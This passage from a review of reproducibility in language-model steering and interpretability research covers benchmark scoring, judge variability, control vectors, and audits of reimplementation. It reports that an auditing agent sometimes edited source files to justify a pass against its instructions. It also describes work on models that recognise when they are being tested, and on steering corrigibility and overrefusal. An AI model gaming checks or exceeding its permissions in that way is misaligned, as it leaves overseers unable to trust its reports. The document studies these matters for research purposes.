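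They suggest two reasons for the higher unfiltered scores. The rerun used a new sample of instructions because Wu and colleagues did not release theirs, and an external judge model may be unstable.

The order of averaging is another possible reason. Suppose one answer scores 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Each has a harmonic mean of 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the scores first gives 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Wu and colleagues describe a harmonic mean for each answer, while Arad and colleagues describe one for each feature, which could mean they averaged the scores first.

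At least one later paper seems to average the scores before taking the harmonic mean. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports averages of 0.74, 1.77 and 1.06 for prompting on Gemma 2 2B. Its overall score of 1.05 is the harmonic mean of those averages. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.70 and 0.73 for prompting on the same model. Other differences may contribute to the gap, but a reader who compared only the overall scores could mistake a change of formula for a better prompt.

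The filter also changes which concepts are averaged, because each concept in this test comes with one feature and is dropped if that feature is rejected. If four concepts score 0.6 and six score 0.1, the average is 0.3. Dropping the six raises it to 0.6, although the method works no better for someone who needs those six. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining four.

In a separate test that counted target words, Arad and colleagues compared the filter with removing features at random. Random removal gave no significant improvement, so the output score identifies features that steer better. A user can use the score to spot features that are unlikely to work, but this experiment doesn't provide replacements for them.

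The disagreement is over how to choose the feature, which "we steered with the autoencoder feature for this concept" doesn't specify. A reimplementer could choose it by its label, by how well it detects the concept, or by its effect on the output. Better labels also helped considerably in *Steering LLMs?*, and Wu and colleagues themselves partly blamed Neuronpedia's labels for the low scores. No selection rule is clearly best yet. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with more of the top-ranked features did not consistently help under any of the ranking methods it tested, and that some highly ranked features had little or negative effect.

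AxBench's low score for autoencoders therefore applies only to particular selection rules. Its finding that prompting does better still holds under the new rule, since prompting scored about twice as high as the best filtered result at either layer.

### Effects that damage the text

A steering effect is much less useful if the text becomes repetitive or false. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, usually on 250 articles per setting, and varied the steering strength from −5 to 5.

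Steering changed sentiment, topic and readability as intended. The average sentiment of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries of news articles rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at a steering strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. An instruction to be optimistic gave 0.27. A strength of 2 looks best by this measure alone.

Above that strength, the models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as positive events that were not in the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Sentiment steering led to more invented facts than readability steering. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

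The models produced toxic text only at high steering strengths, typically above 2, where the output often consisted of repeated toxic words. A toxicity classifier could score this output as successful steering, even though the model had stopped writing summaries.

No single quality measure covers both kinds of damage:

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, or how surprising the text is to a language model | Garbled text | Repetition, which is easy to predict |
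| Share of distinct word pairs | Repetition | Fluent inventions |
| Overlap with a reference summary | Large departures from the content | One false statement in an otherwise accurate summary |
| Judge's fluency score | Garbled or repetitive text | Fluent inventions |

AxBench's three scores would penalise repetition, but a false statement can score well on all three if it is relevant, fluent and full of the target concept. Someone has to compare the answer with its source to find made-up claims. Braun and colleagues found them by reading summaries, and caution that their automated measures can't fully capture subtle ones.

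Text quality also affects comparisons between steering and prompting, because prompting barely reduced it. Combining the two worked best at moderate steering strengths. With a matching instruction in the prompt, Gemma 3 12B needed a steering strength of 0.5 to move the average sentiment to about 0.5, while steering alone needed 1.5. Someone who overlooks such an instruction when reimplementing the method may choose a much higher strength to get the same effect and damage the text.

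### How the judge affects the score

The wording of a judge model's instructions can determine whether steering appears to work. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered answers about climate policy towards values such as social justice. A judge compared steered with unsteered answers, so a preference rate of 50% means no effect. Three wordings of the judge's instructions gave rates of 40%, 48% and 66% on the same 50 items, so at least 13 verdicts differed between the lowest and the highest. The study's main result still held with judges from two model families.

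A judge may give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so some disagreement between wordings is noise. If a judge gives the same verdict on 90% of items when the prompt is repeated and on 85% when it is reworded, the rewording accounts for about 5 of the 15 points of disagreement. *JudgeSense* (2026) made this correction for 25 judges and 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction was large enough to matter in practice.

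Small edits to a judge's prompt can change its ratings. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), removing the list of valid scores from the prompt moved about 30% of ratings by one point. In a ten-question test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two equivalent prompts sometimes produced different majority verdicts over 20 trials. Neither experiment involved steering, but a one-point change on AxBench's scale would be half its range.

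*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used one judge prompt for steered outputs and a slightly different one for its other experiments. The paper includes both prompts but does not test the assumption that the difference has no meaningful effect on the scores. Scoring a few dozen outputs with both prompts would have tested it.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied prompts, rating scales and reasoning effort for ten judge models, and found that the choice of model was the largest source of variation. The judges were still 96.5% accurate on average at deciding whether an answer was correct. Deciding how strongly a text expresses a steered concept is probably harder, since there may be no single right answer.

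In a steering study by Jafari and colleagues, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same outputs under AxBench's protocol. The table shows the three models' agreement for some of the methods on Gemma 2 2B, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Outputs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All methods together | 0.81 |
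| LoRA | 0.83 |
| Difference of means | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 0.65 |
| Direct preference optimisation, a form of finetuning | 0.33 |

The figure for all methods together is higher than most of the individual ones, probably because judges can easily tell a method that works from one that doesn't. For someone reimplementing a difference-of-means vector, the relevant figure is 0.71. The judges differed in leniency but ranked the methods in much the same order, so it is reasonable to try to match a published ranking with a new judge, but not the exact scores.

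A new version of the same judge model may score the same outputs differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests this by comparing four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 on the same data. If an older steering paper names only "GPT-4" as its judge, anyone running such a comparison would first have to guess which version the paper used.

If the provider withdraws a judge model, a team can't rerun the original evaluation. Da Silva and colleagues had to skip part of TruthfulQA for this reason. If the original researchers saved their outputs and scores, a team can still calibrate a replacement judge by having it score the old outputs and comparing its scores with the original ones.

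An open-weight judge avoids dependence on a provider. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses Gemma 2 27B, includes the judge prompt, and reads the probabilities of the answer letters instead of asking the judge to write a verdict. This removes sampling noise. But the options always appear in the same order, so any preference the judge has for a particular letter would remain. The study also compares the judge with two other scorers on the same responses, which helps show whether the results depend on one prompt.

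### What control vectors test

Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one shows that the intervention changed something, but not that the vector's meaning caused the change. Control vectors test other explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| Vector from the same data with shuffled labels | The extraction method or the general topic causes the effect |
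| Vector for an unrelated behaviour | Any meaningful direction has the effect |
| Same vector on unrelated questions | The vector makes a particular answer more likely everywhere |

A control vector made by shuffling the labels must have the same length as the real vector, or the comparison also varies the steering strength. Shuffling makes most of the differences cancel, so the control vector is usually short and needs rescaling. It also needs the same layer, positions and number of samples as the real vector.

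A random vector is a fairly easy control to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity to any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If it has length 5, it moves the activation only about 0.08 units along a direction that represents, say, politeness. A vector for an unrelated behaviour is harder to beat because it is more likely to affect the text coherently.

A single random vector is not enough, since it may be unusually weak or strong. Comparing the steering vector with 19 random vectors allows a simple test. If the steering vector were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only 5% of the time.

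A steering vector can outperform a random vector without being specific to its intended value. In the study of climate answers, Pan and colleagues built vectors for four values by subtracting activations under a neutral prompt from those under a prompt with a value-specific persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors from this and two similar methods had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another, so moving the activation one unit towards one value also moved it at least 0.7 units towards the others. All four vectors could outperform a random one while doing little more than making the answers more opinionated.

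To test for this, Pan and colleagues subtract the average effect on the other values, which they call spillover, from the effect on the target. On Llama 3.2 3B, steering raised the target's preference rate to 55.2%, with spillover at 49.4%, for a net effect of about 6 points. Adjusting the coefficients to cancel the overlap increased the net effect to 14 points. Most of that gain came from spillover, which fell to 42.9%. The target rate rose only 1.6 points, to 56.8%, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the improvement.

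Side effects can also run in one direction only. In the steered summaries, the toxicity vector made sentiment more negative in Qwen3 32B, but the sentiment vector hardly affected toxicity. Testing only the sentiment vector's effect on toxicity would have missed the side effect.

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should leave intact: general abilities, behaviours related to the target, and those related behaviours under changed conditions. They study steering against overrefusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. A suitable test must also include harmful requests, because a vector that suppresses all refusal would do well on the harmless ones.

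### Shared benchmarks and intended uses

Most steering papers introduce a method together with its own data and scoring, and the method usually does well under those conditions. A shared benchmark would let researchers compare methods on the same tasks and make it harder to leave damage to general abilities out of the reported results. It would also give reimplementers known results to match before moving on to new data.

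To serve that purpose, a benchmark has to fix more than its list of concepts. Fixed test items, saved outputs and an explicit formula for AxBench's overall score would have made it much easier to explain why Arad and colleagues got higher scores even without their filter.

A benchmark can also test a method on something other than its main purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AxBench does this with sparse autoencoders. In AxBench, the model is told to write about a known concept. Prompting is good at this because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are most useful when the concept is unknown and so can't be named in a prompt, for example when a researcher wants to find out which features of a headline predict how many readers click on it.

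This reply accepts AxBench's result but limits its scope. It supports continuing to use autoencoders to discover concepts, but doesn't suggest that they will beat prompting when the concept is already known. If a paper uses an autoencoder to find a concept and then to steer the model, the two steps need separate tests. A prompt that names the concept is a fair baseline for the steering step.

The choice of task can also change how ordinary steering vectors compare with prompting. In AxBench, prompting scored far above difference-of-means vectors on both Gemma models. In the summary study, steering generally controlled the text more strongly than prompting on small models and about equally well on large ones. Sentiment and readability affect a whole text, whereas many of AxBench's concepts are specific words or topics. AxBench also includes fluency and relevance in its overall score, while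 the summary study measured control and quality separately. To find out whether steering beats prompting on its own task, a team would need to test both there, with the same judge and the same limit on loss of quality.

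## Audits of reproducibility in interpretability and machine learning

The cases so far show that a missing detail can change a steering result, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common the problem is. No known audit measures how often steering papers omit details needed to reimplement their methods. The closest evidence comes from audits of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, and from larger audits of machine learning and finance.

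### Rerunning interpretability research

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system based on the coding agent Claude Code. It reads a research project, runs the code and fills in a pass-or-fail checklist. They tested it on 30 projects: ten replications of published work, written by AI agents; ten agent-written studies of open questions; and ten human-written repositories that accompany research papers. Only the human-written repositories are direct evidence about published research. Of these, the closest to steering is the original repository for function vectors, one of the methods that da Silva and colleagues tested.

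The evaluation has four parts:

1. An agent compares the plan, code, results and conclusions. It also looks for error bars or significance tests, and for reasons behind the main choices.
2. It runs each block of code and checks that the block computes what the description says it does.
3. In a new session, an agent repeats the experiment from the plan, the code and a walkthrough of the code. It can't see the final report, because it might copy the published numbers. Another agent then compares the results, with a tolerance of 5%.
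4. An agent tests whether the finding generalises.

Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted a check as passed only if the project passed it every time.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects with at least one reproducibility failure | Over 90% |
| Projects with at least one coherence failure | 80% |
| Average failure rate of the code checks | 60% |
| Average failure rate of the consistency checks | 27.3% |
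| No adequate measure of uncertainty or significance | 80% |
| Plan and implementation don't match | 23.3% |
| Choices or conclusions lack justification | 23.3% |
| Effect too small to support the conclusion | 6.7% |

The figure of over 90% is less serious than it sounds. One of the code checks fails a project for repeating code, which doesn't stop anyone from reproducing a result. Human evaluators agreed with the agent on that check less than half the time. There are also about ten reproducibility checks, so even if a project had only an independent 10% chance of failing each one, about 65% of projects would fail at least one.

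Six of the ten human-written repositories reported uncertainty adequately, compared with none of the 20 agent-written projects. But the human-written repositories still had serious gaps. One on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of the paper's evaluations, and another on how models track characters' beliefs contained a notebook file that wouldn't open. The published results may be correct in both cases, but a second team can't rerun those parts.

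One mismatch came from a research agent's replication of a study on how GPT-2 predicts three-letter acronyms. The agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for the circuit it identified, meaning the set of model components responsible for the behaviour. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three runs, which is outside the 5% tolerance. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while MechEvalAgent followed the stated instructions and used the whole dataset. The human evaluator missed the problem. The omission wasn't hiding a bad result, since the full dataset gave a better score. The error was in the agent's replication, not the published study.

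Human evaluators found 87 problems across the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had missed. The 20 it missed included a score that was described as an average over several tasks but came from one. Agreement with the human evaluators was above 80%, but averaged about 45% for versions of the system that couldn't run code. The human evaluators were three of the paper's authors, and each project had one evaluator, so outsiders need to confirm these figures.

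In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

### Testing a claim without its paper

Agents can also test a finding without any of the original materials. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that designs and runs interpretability experiments. The researchers selected 16 recent papers on nine topics and gave Mechanist and two other AI systems only the target claim from each. The systems were not allowed to open the papers or their code.

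Asking a system to reproduce a finding without the original method description tests the claim, not the description. For example, a system checking whether adding a corrigibility vector makes Llama 2 7B Chat more willing to accept changes could write its own contrast pairs, sweep the layers and coefficients, and confirm the claim without learning how Panickssery and colleagues normalised their vectors. That would be good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one particular setup, but it wouldn't show whether another team could follow the original description, which the system never had.

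Human experts rated the reliability of the systems' experiments and gave Mechanist 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. The published scores don't show how many of the claims were confirmed. A system could get credit for a result that differed from the original if it gave a plausible explanation for the difference.

Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 points below Mechanist, and AI Scientist, an older system for automated research, scored 31 to 38 points below it. Wang and colleagues attribute AI Scientist's low scores mainly to practical problems, such as missing software packages and unusual dataset layouts, which used up its budget before it finished. If AI Scientist had been the only system tested, readers could easily have mistaken an unfinished run for evidence against a claim.

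### Explanations of random networks

Even a result that reproduces perfectly may not mean much. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard analysis methods, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, and anyone who repeated the analysis on the same data would have found the same regions.

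*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its example, the experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with random weights and looked for correlations between its activations and the sentiment of each sentence. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe could predict sentiment from the activations to some extent.

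Chance can explain the correlations, since 200 tests of pure noise would produce about ten p-values below 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests would remove them. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because a random network's activations still depend on the words in the text, and a classifier can use that information even though the network hasn't learned anything about sentiment. Earlier studies had also obtained plausible explanations of random networks from sparse autoencoders and from methods that score the importance of each input or search for circuits.

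The paper's basic remedy is to apply the same method to copies of the network with randomised weights. This tests whether the analysis would seem to work on a model that had learned nothing, whereas random steering vectors test whether the direction matters. As with random vectors, about 20 copies are enough for a test at the 5% level.

For steering, the random-network test is most useful when researchers argue that a model represents a concept because its activations separate two kinds of prompt. Walsh and Barkett, for example, relied on this kind of separation between settled and open outcomes in Gemma 3 4B. The two kinds of prompt necessarily differ in wording, so a randomised copy of Gemma might separate many of the pairs too. The test is less useful for steered text, because a random network produces gibberish with or without a steering vector.

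*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides the ways an explanation can fail into four kinds. All of them have counterparts in the steering experiments:

| Failure | Meaning | Example from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the seed, data or settings | With 24 examples, the difference-of-means gain on Gemma 2 2B was smaller than its spread across training sets |
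| Misspecification | No explanation of the chosen kind fits well | One vector describes a dataset poorly if its pair differences point in many directions |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Seven prompt types produced quite different vectors with similar average effects |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | In the NormBank test, vectors for social norms often followed the answer letter |

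Better reporting only partly helps with these problems. A paper could describe every setting of the NormBank experiment, and other teams could reproduce its scores exactly, without anyone noticing that the vector tracked letters.

The paper takes a practical view of explanation, but argues that even if a steering vector only needs to work, testing whether it works still requires a null comparison and a measure of uncertainty. Null comparisons take little compute, since shuffling the labels or randomising one part of the network requires no retraining. The paper supports its argument with examples but doesn't estimate how many published findings would fail such a test.

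### Conflicting results and how to track them

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small neural networks learn group operations, such as combining two permutations. In 2025, a third paper found that each explanation was partly correct, but that the two could not be compared directly because the studies had used different experimental methods. A reader of only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

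Lan and colleagues presented their response at ACL in July 2026. They want a shared platform where researchers can post critiques, failed replications and partial results at any time, instead of leaving them in chat servers and social media threads. The community would turn the most useful lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge or revise.

They also propose software that links each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark every claim that depended on it and notify the people following those claims. In DoLa's case, when da Silva and colleagues found the scoring error, the system would have warned researchers who had relied on the original TruthfulQA gain.

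Lan and colleagues answer two objections that apply directly to steering. The first is that practical success is enough, so a model that steers well needs no further audit. They reply that someone still has to define "steering well" and check that the benchmark resembles real use. The second is that standards would discourage new methods. They reply that the proposed guidelines would be minimal and that the community could remove any that seemed arbitrary.

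The platform's main weakness is that it needs many active users and doesn't have them yet. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues hope public profiles listing a person's reviews and reproductions will help, but they haven't tested this.

The proposal is also too general to guide a reimplementation. Its sample guideline for steering is to evaluate on diverse benchmarks, because steering can weaken when the data change. This is good advice, but a paper could follow it without reporting the length of its steering vectors or the token where steering begins. A single pair of conflicting papers also shows only that hidden differences in method can matter, and is too little evidence to estimate how often they do.

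### Attempts to reimplement 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the largest direct attempt to measure whether machine-learning papers contain enough information to be reproduced, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Raff tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%).

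A reproduction usually counted as successful if it confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. The standard for speed claims was loose enough that a 300-fold improvement could confirm a claimed 700-fold one. The same tolerance would be far too loose for steering, where doubling the coefficient can turn coherent text into repetition.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether they were related to success:

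| Feature | p-value |
|---|---|
| An author replied to questions | 0.00000006 |
| The paper stated its hyperparameters or how the authors chose them | 0.000008 |
| The authors had released code | 0.21 |
| Year of publication | 0.96 |

With 26 tests, a strict correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.002, and the first two features would still pass easily. Readability had the strongest relationship, but Raff measured it by how many readings a paper needed before the implementation was mostly complete. A paper with missing details would probably need more readings, so this measure partly reflects missing details too.

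The success rate can't be applied to steering papers, because one researcher chose the sample according to personal interest and every paper in it predates current language models. Few people have repeated the exercise. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in AI, found that only about one in six focused on replication with new code or data, and called the subject "highly understudied".

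### How much the authors' materials help

In some areas of machine learning, a team trying to reproduce a study usually has no code to consult. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found links to the analysis code in only 19 of 101 studies.

In a November 2026 audit, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao examined 324 finance papers that use natural experiments, which are events such as new state laws that affect some firms but not others. AI agents searched for each paper's data and code, rebuilt the data where necessary and re-estimated the main result. A result counted as reproduced if it had the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10, and a size close to the published one, usually within 25%.

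| Authors' data or code | Results reproduced | Rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 15 of 18 | 83% | 61% to 94% |
| Not found | 113 of 287 | 39% | 34% to 45% |

The first group has only 18 papers, so one more failure would lower its rate by almost six percentage points. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be quite different from 44 points.

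The comparison doesn't show that the materials caused the difference. Authors who share their files may also work more carefully, describe their methods better or have stronger results. Papers with available materials might study events that are easier to analyse. Gao and Xiao address the last possibility by comparing papers that use the same natural experiment, and find a gap of 46 percentage points. The standard error is 12.5, so values from about 22 to 71 are plausible. The gap is still 45 points after they account for the type of journal, the strength of the published result and other characteristics. None of these adjustments can account for how careful the authors were.

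Gao and Xiao also counted materials as "not found" when a journal's website blocked the agents, even if the authors had shared them. This is reasonable for measuring how much the files helped, since the agents couldn't use them, but it makes it harder to compare authors who share with authors who don't.

Raff found no clear relationship between released code and successful reproduction. This seems to conflict with the finance results, probably because Raff deliberately ignored the code, while the finance agents used whatever they found. Together, the audits suggest that code helps mainly by supplying details that the paper lacks, and that authors who release code don't necessarily write more complete descriptions. This is only suggestive because the fields and methods are so different.

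Complete materials seem to help even more. In the finance audit, only 8 of the 20 papers with materials included data, so the agents had to rebuild the data for the other 12. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents started from the authors' full replication packages, and all the completed audits reproduced the headline results within 15%, usually almost exactly.

The missing data may explain many of the failures in the finance audit. In 141 of the 163 unreproduced results with known sample sizes, the agents' sample size differed from the published one by more than 1%. Missing contrast pairs are a similar problem for steering.

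### The effect of a wrong guess

Gao and Xiao also used a multiverse analysis to measure how much the results depended on individual choices. For each paper, the agents listed the decisions behind the main estimate, typically 26, and the reasonable options for each. They then varied the most important decisions and re-estimated the result for every combination of options, usually 192 per paper.

For 50 of 306 claims (16%), one choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the versions with one option and in no more than 10% with another. The most influential choice was most often the definition of the outcome variable, and scoring rules are similarly important in steering.

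The results for claims that the agents had already reproduced are the closest to a reimplementer's situation:

| Choices that differ from the paper's | Versions that support the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 or more | 47% |

The first figure is below 100% mainly because the multiverse analysis often used a stricter statistical test than the original paper did. A team that guessed three settings differently would get a supporting result only about half the time, even though the original result had reproduced and every guess was defensible. Steering experiments may be more or less sensitive, and nobody has run the same analysis on them.

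For each claim, the agents picked the four to six choices that most threatened it, and they found that 42% of these choices were unstated in the papers. A second agent checked 116 of the choices and coded 34% as unstated, compared with 42% in the first agent's coding of the same ones. Both figures cover only the riskiest choices, so they don't estimate how much a typical paper omits.

### What each kind of audit can detect

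The audits fall into three groups. People such as Raff write new code from the paper, automated systems such as MechEvalAgent rerun the original materials, and systems such as Mechanist test the claim alone. They detect different problems:

| Problem | Human reimplementation | Automated rerun | Claim-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper omits a setting | Yes, because the person has to guess it | Only if the agent compares the paper with the code | No |
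| A file is missing or the code doesn't run | No, if the person ignores the code | Yes | No |
| The code differs from the description | Only as an unexplained mismatch | Yes | No |
| A bug in the original code inflates the result | Often, as a mismatch | Not from matching numbers alone | Sometimes, if the claim fails |
| The finding depends on one particular setup | Only with further experiments | Only with a generalisation test | Yes, if the system runs the test competently |

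Rerunning the code would repeat the DoLa scoring error, while a correct reimplementation would reveal it by producing different results. The acronym case is the opposite, because the shortcut was visible in the code but not in the report.

In the audits, human reimplementers did better when papers stated their hyperparameters, and AI agents did better when they had the authors' files. Practical problems such as missing packages and failed model loading interrupted the automated systems in both interpretability studies, so it is important to check for such problems before attributing a failed automated run to the paper.

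The main argument for using agents is that they save time. According to Gao and Xiao, human teams in an earlier study spent an average of 13 active days on each article, even with the authors' data and code. MechEvalAgent took about an hour for a human-written repository, although it did less than those teams.

But Gao and Xiao warn that they can't tell when an agent is recalling a paper instead of analysing it, and that their models were probably trained on most of the papers. This is a particular problem for testing method descriptions. An agent asked to implement CAA from the paper might recall the normalisation step from public code and add it without comment, which would make the description look more complete than it is. Requiring the agent to quote the sentence that supports each setting would expose some of these cases, and using papers published after the model's training would prevent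 most of them.

An audit of steering papers could also avoid the main weakness of the finance comparison by giving one group only the text of each paper in a random sample and another group both the text and the code. Both groups would work on the same papers, so any gap between the groups' success rates couldn't be explained by differences between authors who share code and authors who don't.

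## How to report missing details and the assumptions made in their place

When a steering paper leaves out a setting, a reimplementer can look for it elsewhere, ask the authors, choose a default, sweep the setting, or narrow the claim. Any of these can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the reimplementer used for each gap, and whether they made that choice before or after seeing the scores.

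### Looking for the value and asking for it

A value missing from the method section may be in an appendix, a caption, an earlier version of the paper or the code. CAA's normalisation step, for example, appears only under Limitations. A printed equation may also differ from the one the researchers ran. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham et al., 2026) uses a steering direction that depends on the current activation. Its main equation multiplies that direction by a step size, but according to a later remark, all the experiments first scaled the direction to length one. If the direction has length 5, a step size of 2 moves the activation 10 units under the main equation and 2 units in the version used in the experiments.

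A code repository's history can also supply missing details. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that works out how to run a paper's experiments and packages the procedure for the next team. In one case, the released code no longer matched the architecture in the paper. The agents found a revision that did and took the remaining settings from it. A later run came close to the published error values.

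Sometimes the paper and the code give different values. For another paper, the agents found a learning rate of 0.0001 in the text and 0.001 in the code. ReproBridge uses the paper's value in such cases and records the conflict. That is the right choice for testing the method as described, but the published numbers may have come from the code's value, so a team that wants to match them should run the experiment with both.

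If the search fails, it is worth writing to the authors. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) note in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* that Raff's success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 63.5% overall. Some of that difference may be because authors of sound papers are more willing to answer. An open question, such as "How long were the vectors after normalisation?", is better than one that suggests the answer. The reimplementer should record the question, the date, the reply or lack of one, and whether the author checked the code or answered from memory.

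### Choosing a default, sweeping or narrowing the claim

A default needs a reason other than the score it produces. Wang and colleagues had people rerun the experiments and required them to fix any unspecified seeds and numbers of repetitions before looking at the results. The people rerunning the experiments could not settle an ambiguity by picking the reading closest to the published score.

One of the papers in that study didn't specify how to combine four distances between formulas. An AI agent added them and reported 60, while averaging them gave 15. Because the results differ so much, it is tempting to choose the reading that matches the published number. If only two readings are plausible and one matches exactly, the match is fairly good evidence for that reading. With 100 plausible combinations, one may match by chance. In both cases, the team used the published number to choose the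 setting, so it can't also count the match as independent confirmation.

Sweeping a missing setting is better than choosing a default when the setting is likely to matter and each run is short. If neither is possible, the team can test a narrower claim. For example, a team without the original contrast pairs can't test whether the original vector has the published effect, but it can test whether a vector built from new corrigibility questions makes the model more corrigible. The title and abstract should then describe the narrower claim.

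### How published studies record their choices

Jacopin compares the original rhyming experiment with the new one in a seven-row table covering the model, transcoder, feature search, intervention, prompt, measurement and number of poems. In the caption, Jacopin identifies the feature search as the difference that most limits the conclusions. Readers learn more from this than from a list that treats a new graphics card and a new method as equally important.

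Before the main runs, Jacopin wrote down which outcomes would suggest improvisation, which would suggest that the search had found the wrong features, and which would count as partial. Each of the twelve related tests used a significance threshold of 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004. The recount of rhyme endings came later, so Jacopin labels it exploratory and prints the results under all six counting rules. For one model, the direction of the effect depends on which rule is used.

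Nasvytis compares the models and benchmark, the hardware, the implementation defaults and the scoring method with those of the original study, and states how each is expected to affect the results. The description of the defaults is too vague. It mentions "my own engineering defaults" without giving the values, so a reader can't tell from it which coefficients and windows the search covered.

The scoring is better documented. Before the full evaluation, Nasvytis said that the report would include results from both the original parser and an extended one, which ruled out reporting only the more favorable results.

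*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has a particularly useful record of layers and coefficients. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises that someone is testing it (evaluation awareness), then steered the model towards or away from this recognition. They give the steering strength as a percentage of the median activation norm at each steered layer, much like Raj's relative strength.

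Their first sweep covered 11 groups of six layers at strengths of 4%, 8% and 12%. They kept the setting that changed the rate of section signs most, provided that accuracy on a question-answering test stayed within 5 percentage points of the unsteered score. A second sweep tried finer steps around the best setting. For steering away from evaluation at layers 20 to 40, two of its results were:

| Strength at each layer | Answers with a section sign | Change in accuracy |
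|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 98.1% | |
| 12% (used) | 46.6% | −0.2 points |
| 13% | 40.0% | −4.0 points |

The 5-point rule would have selected 13%, but Donnelly and colleagues chose 12%. That fits their main text better, because the text describes the setting as the most effective one that didn't reduce performance. Readers can notice the discrepancy and judge it harmless only because the table includes a setting the researchers rejected.

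*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) studies small models of fluid flow instead of language models, but its record-keeping would also suit a steering paper. Each result is tagged "confirmatory" if Modgil fixed the rule in advance and opened the test data once, "exploratory" if it came from data used to develop the method, or "post hoc" if Modgil chose the analysis after seeing the results. A dated log lists every departure from the plan, including crashes and power cuts.

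In the last of three studies, Modgil built models with two controls, one for the overall strength of a flow and one for its spatial pattern. Both controls had to work in at least four of five newly trained models, but they did so in three. Modgil had already written the verdict for that outcome, that the design works "in most, but not reliably in all, training runs". A backup rule for finding the pattern control succeeded in the two models where the main rule had failed. Counting success under either rule would have given five out of five, but Modgil marked that reading as post hoc and left the verdict unchanged.

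### An assumption log

An assumption log lists all these choices in one table. ReproBridge produces a similar table, which records where each gap is, the choice made, the reason for it, how sensitive the result is to it, and which experiments it affects. Its 36 packages contain 932 entries, or about 26 per paper, even though every paper had released code. AI agents wrote the entries and some may be trivial, but a log with only two or three rows is probably incomplete.

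Suppose a team reimplements the corrigibility result for Llama 2 7B Chat from the text of the CAA paper, without using its code. The team measures the gap between the scores at coefficients of 1 and −1. The published gaps are 0.91 − 0.20 = 0.71 on the multiple-choice questions and 4.70 − 2.30 = 2.4 on the open-ended ones. The team gets gaps of 0.59 and 2.1. The team, its choices and its results are invented for this example.

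| Missing item | Value chosen (illustrative) | Basis (illustrative) | Alternatives tested (illustrative) | Gap with the alternative (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common length of the vectors | Average raw length over the seven behaviours | Raj's rule, which fits the paper's wording | Raw length; length 1 | 0.66; 0.11 |
| First steered token | The tag that ends the user's turn | It follows the user's text and comes before the answer | First token of the answer | 0.55 |
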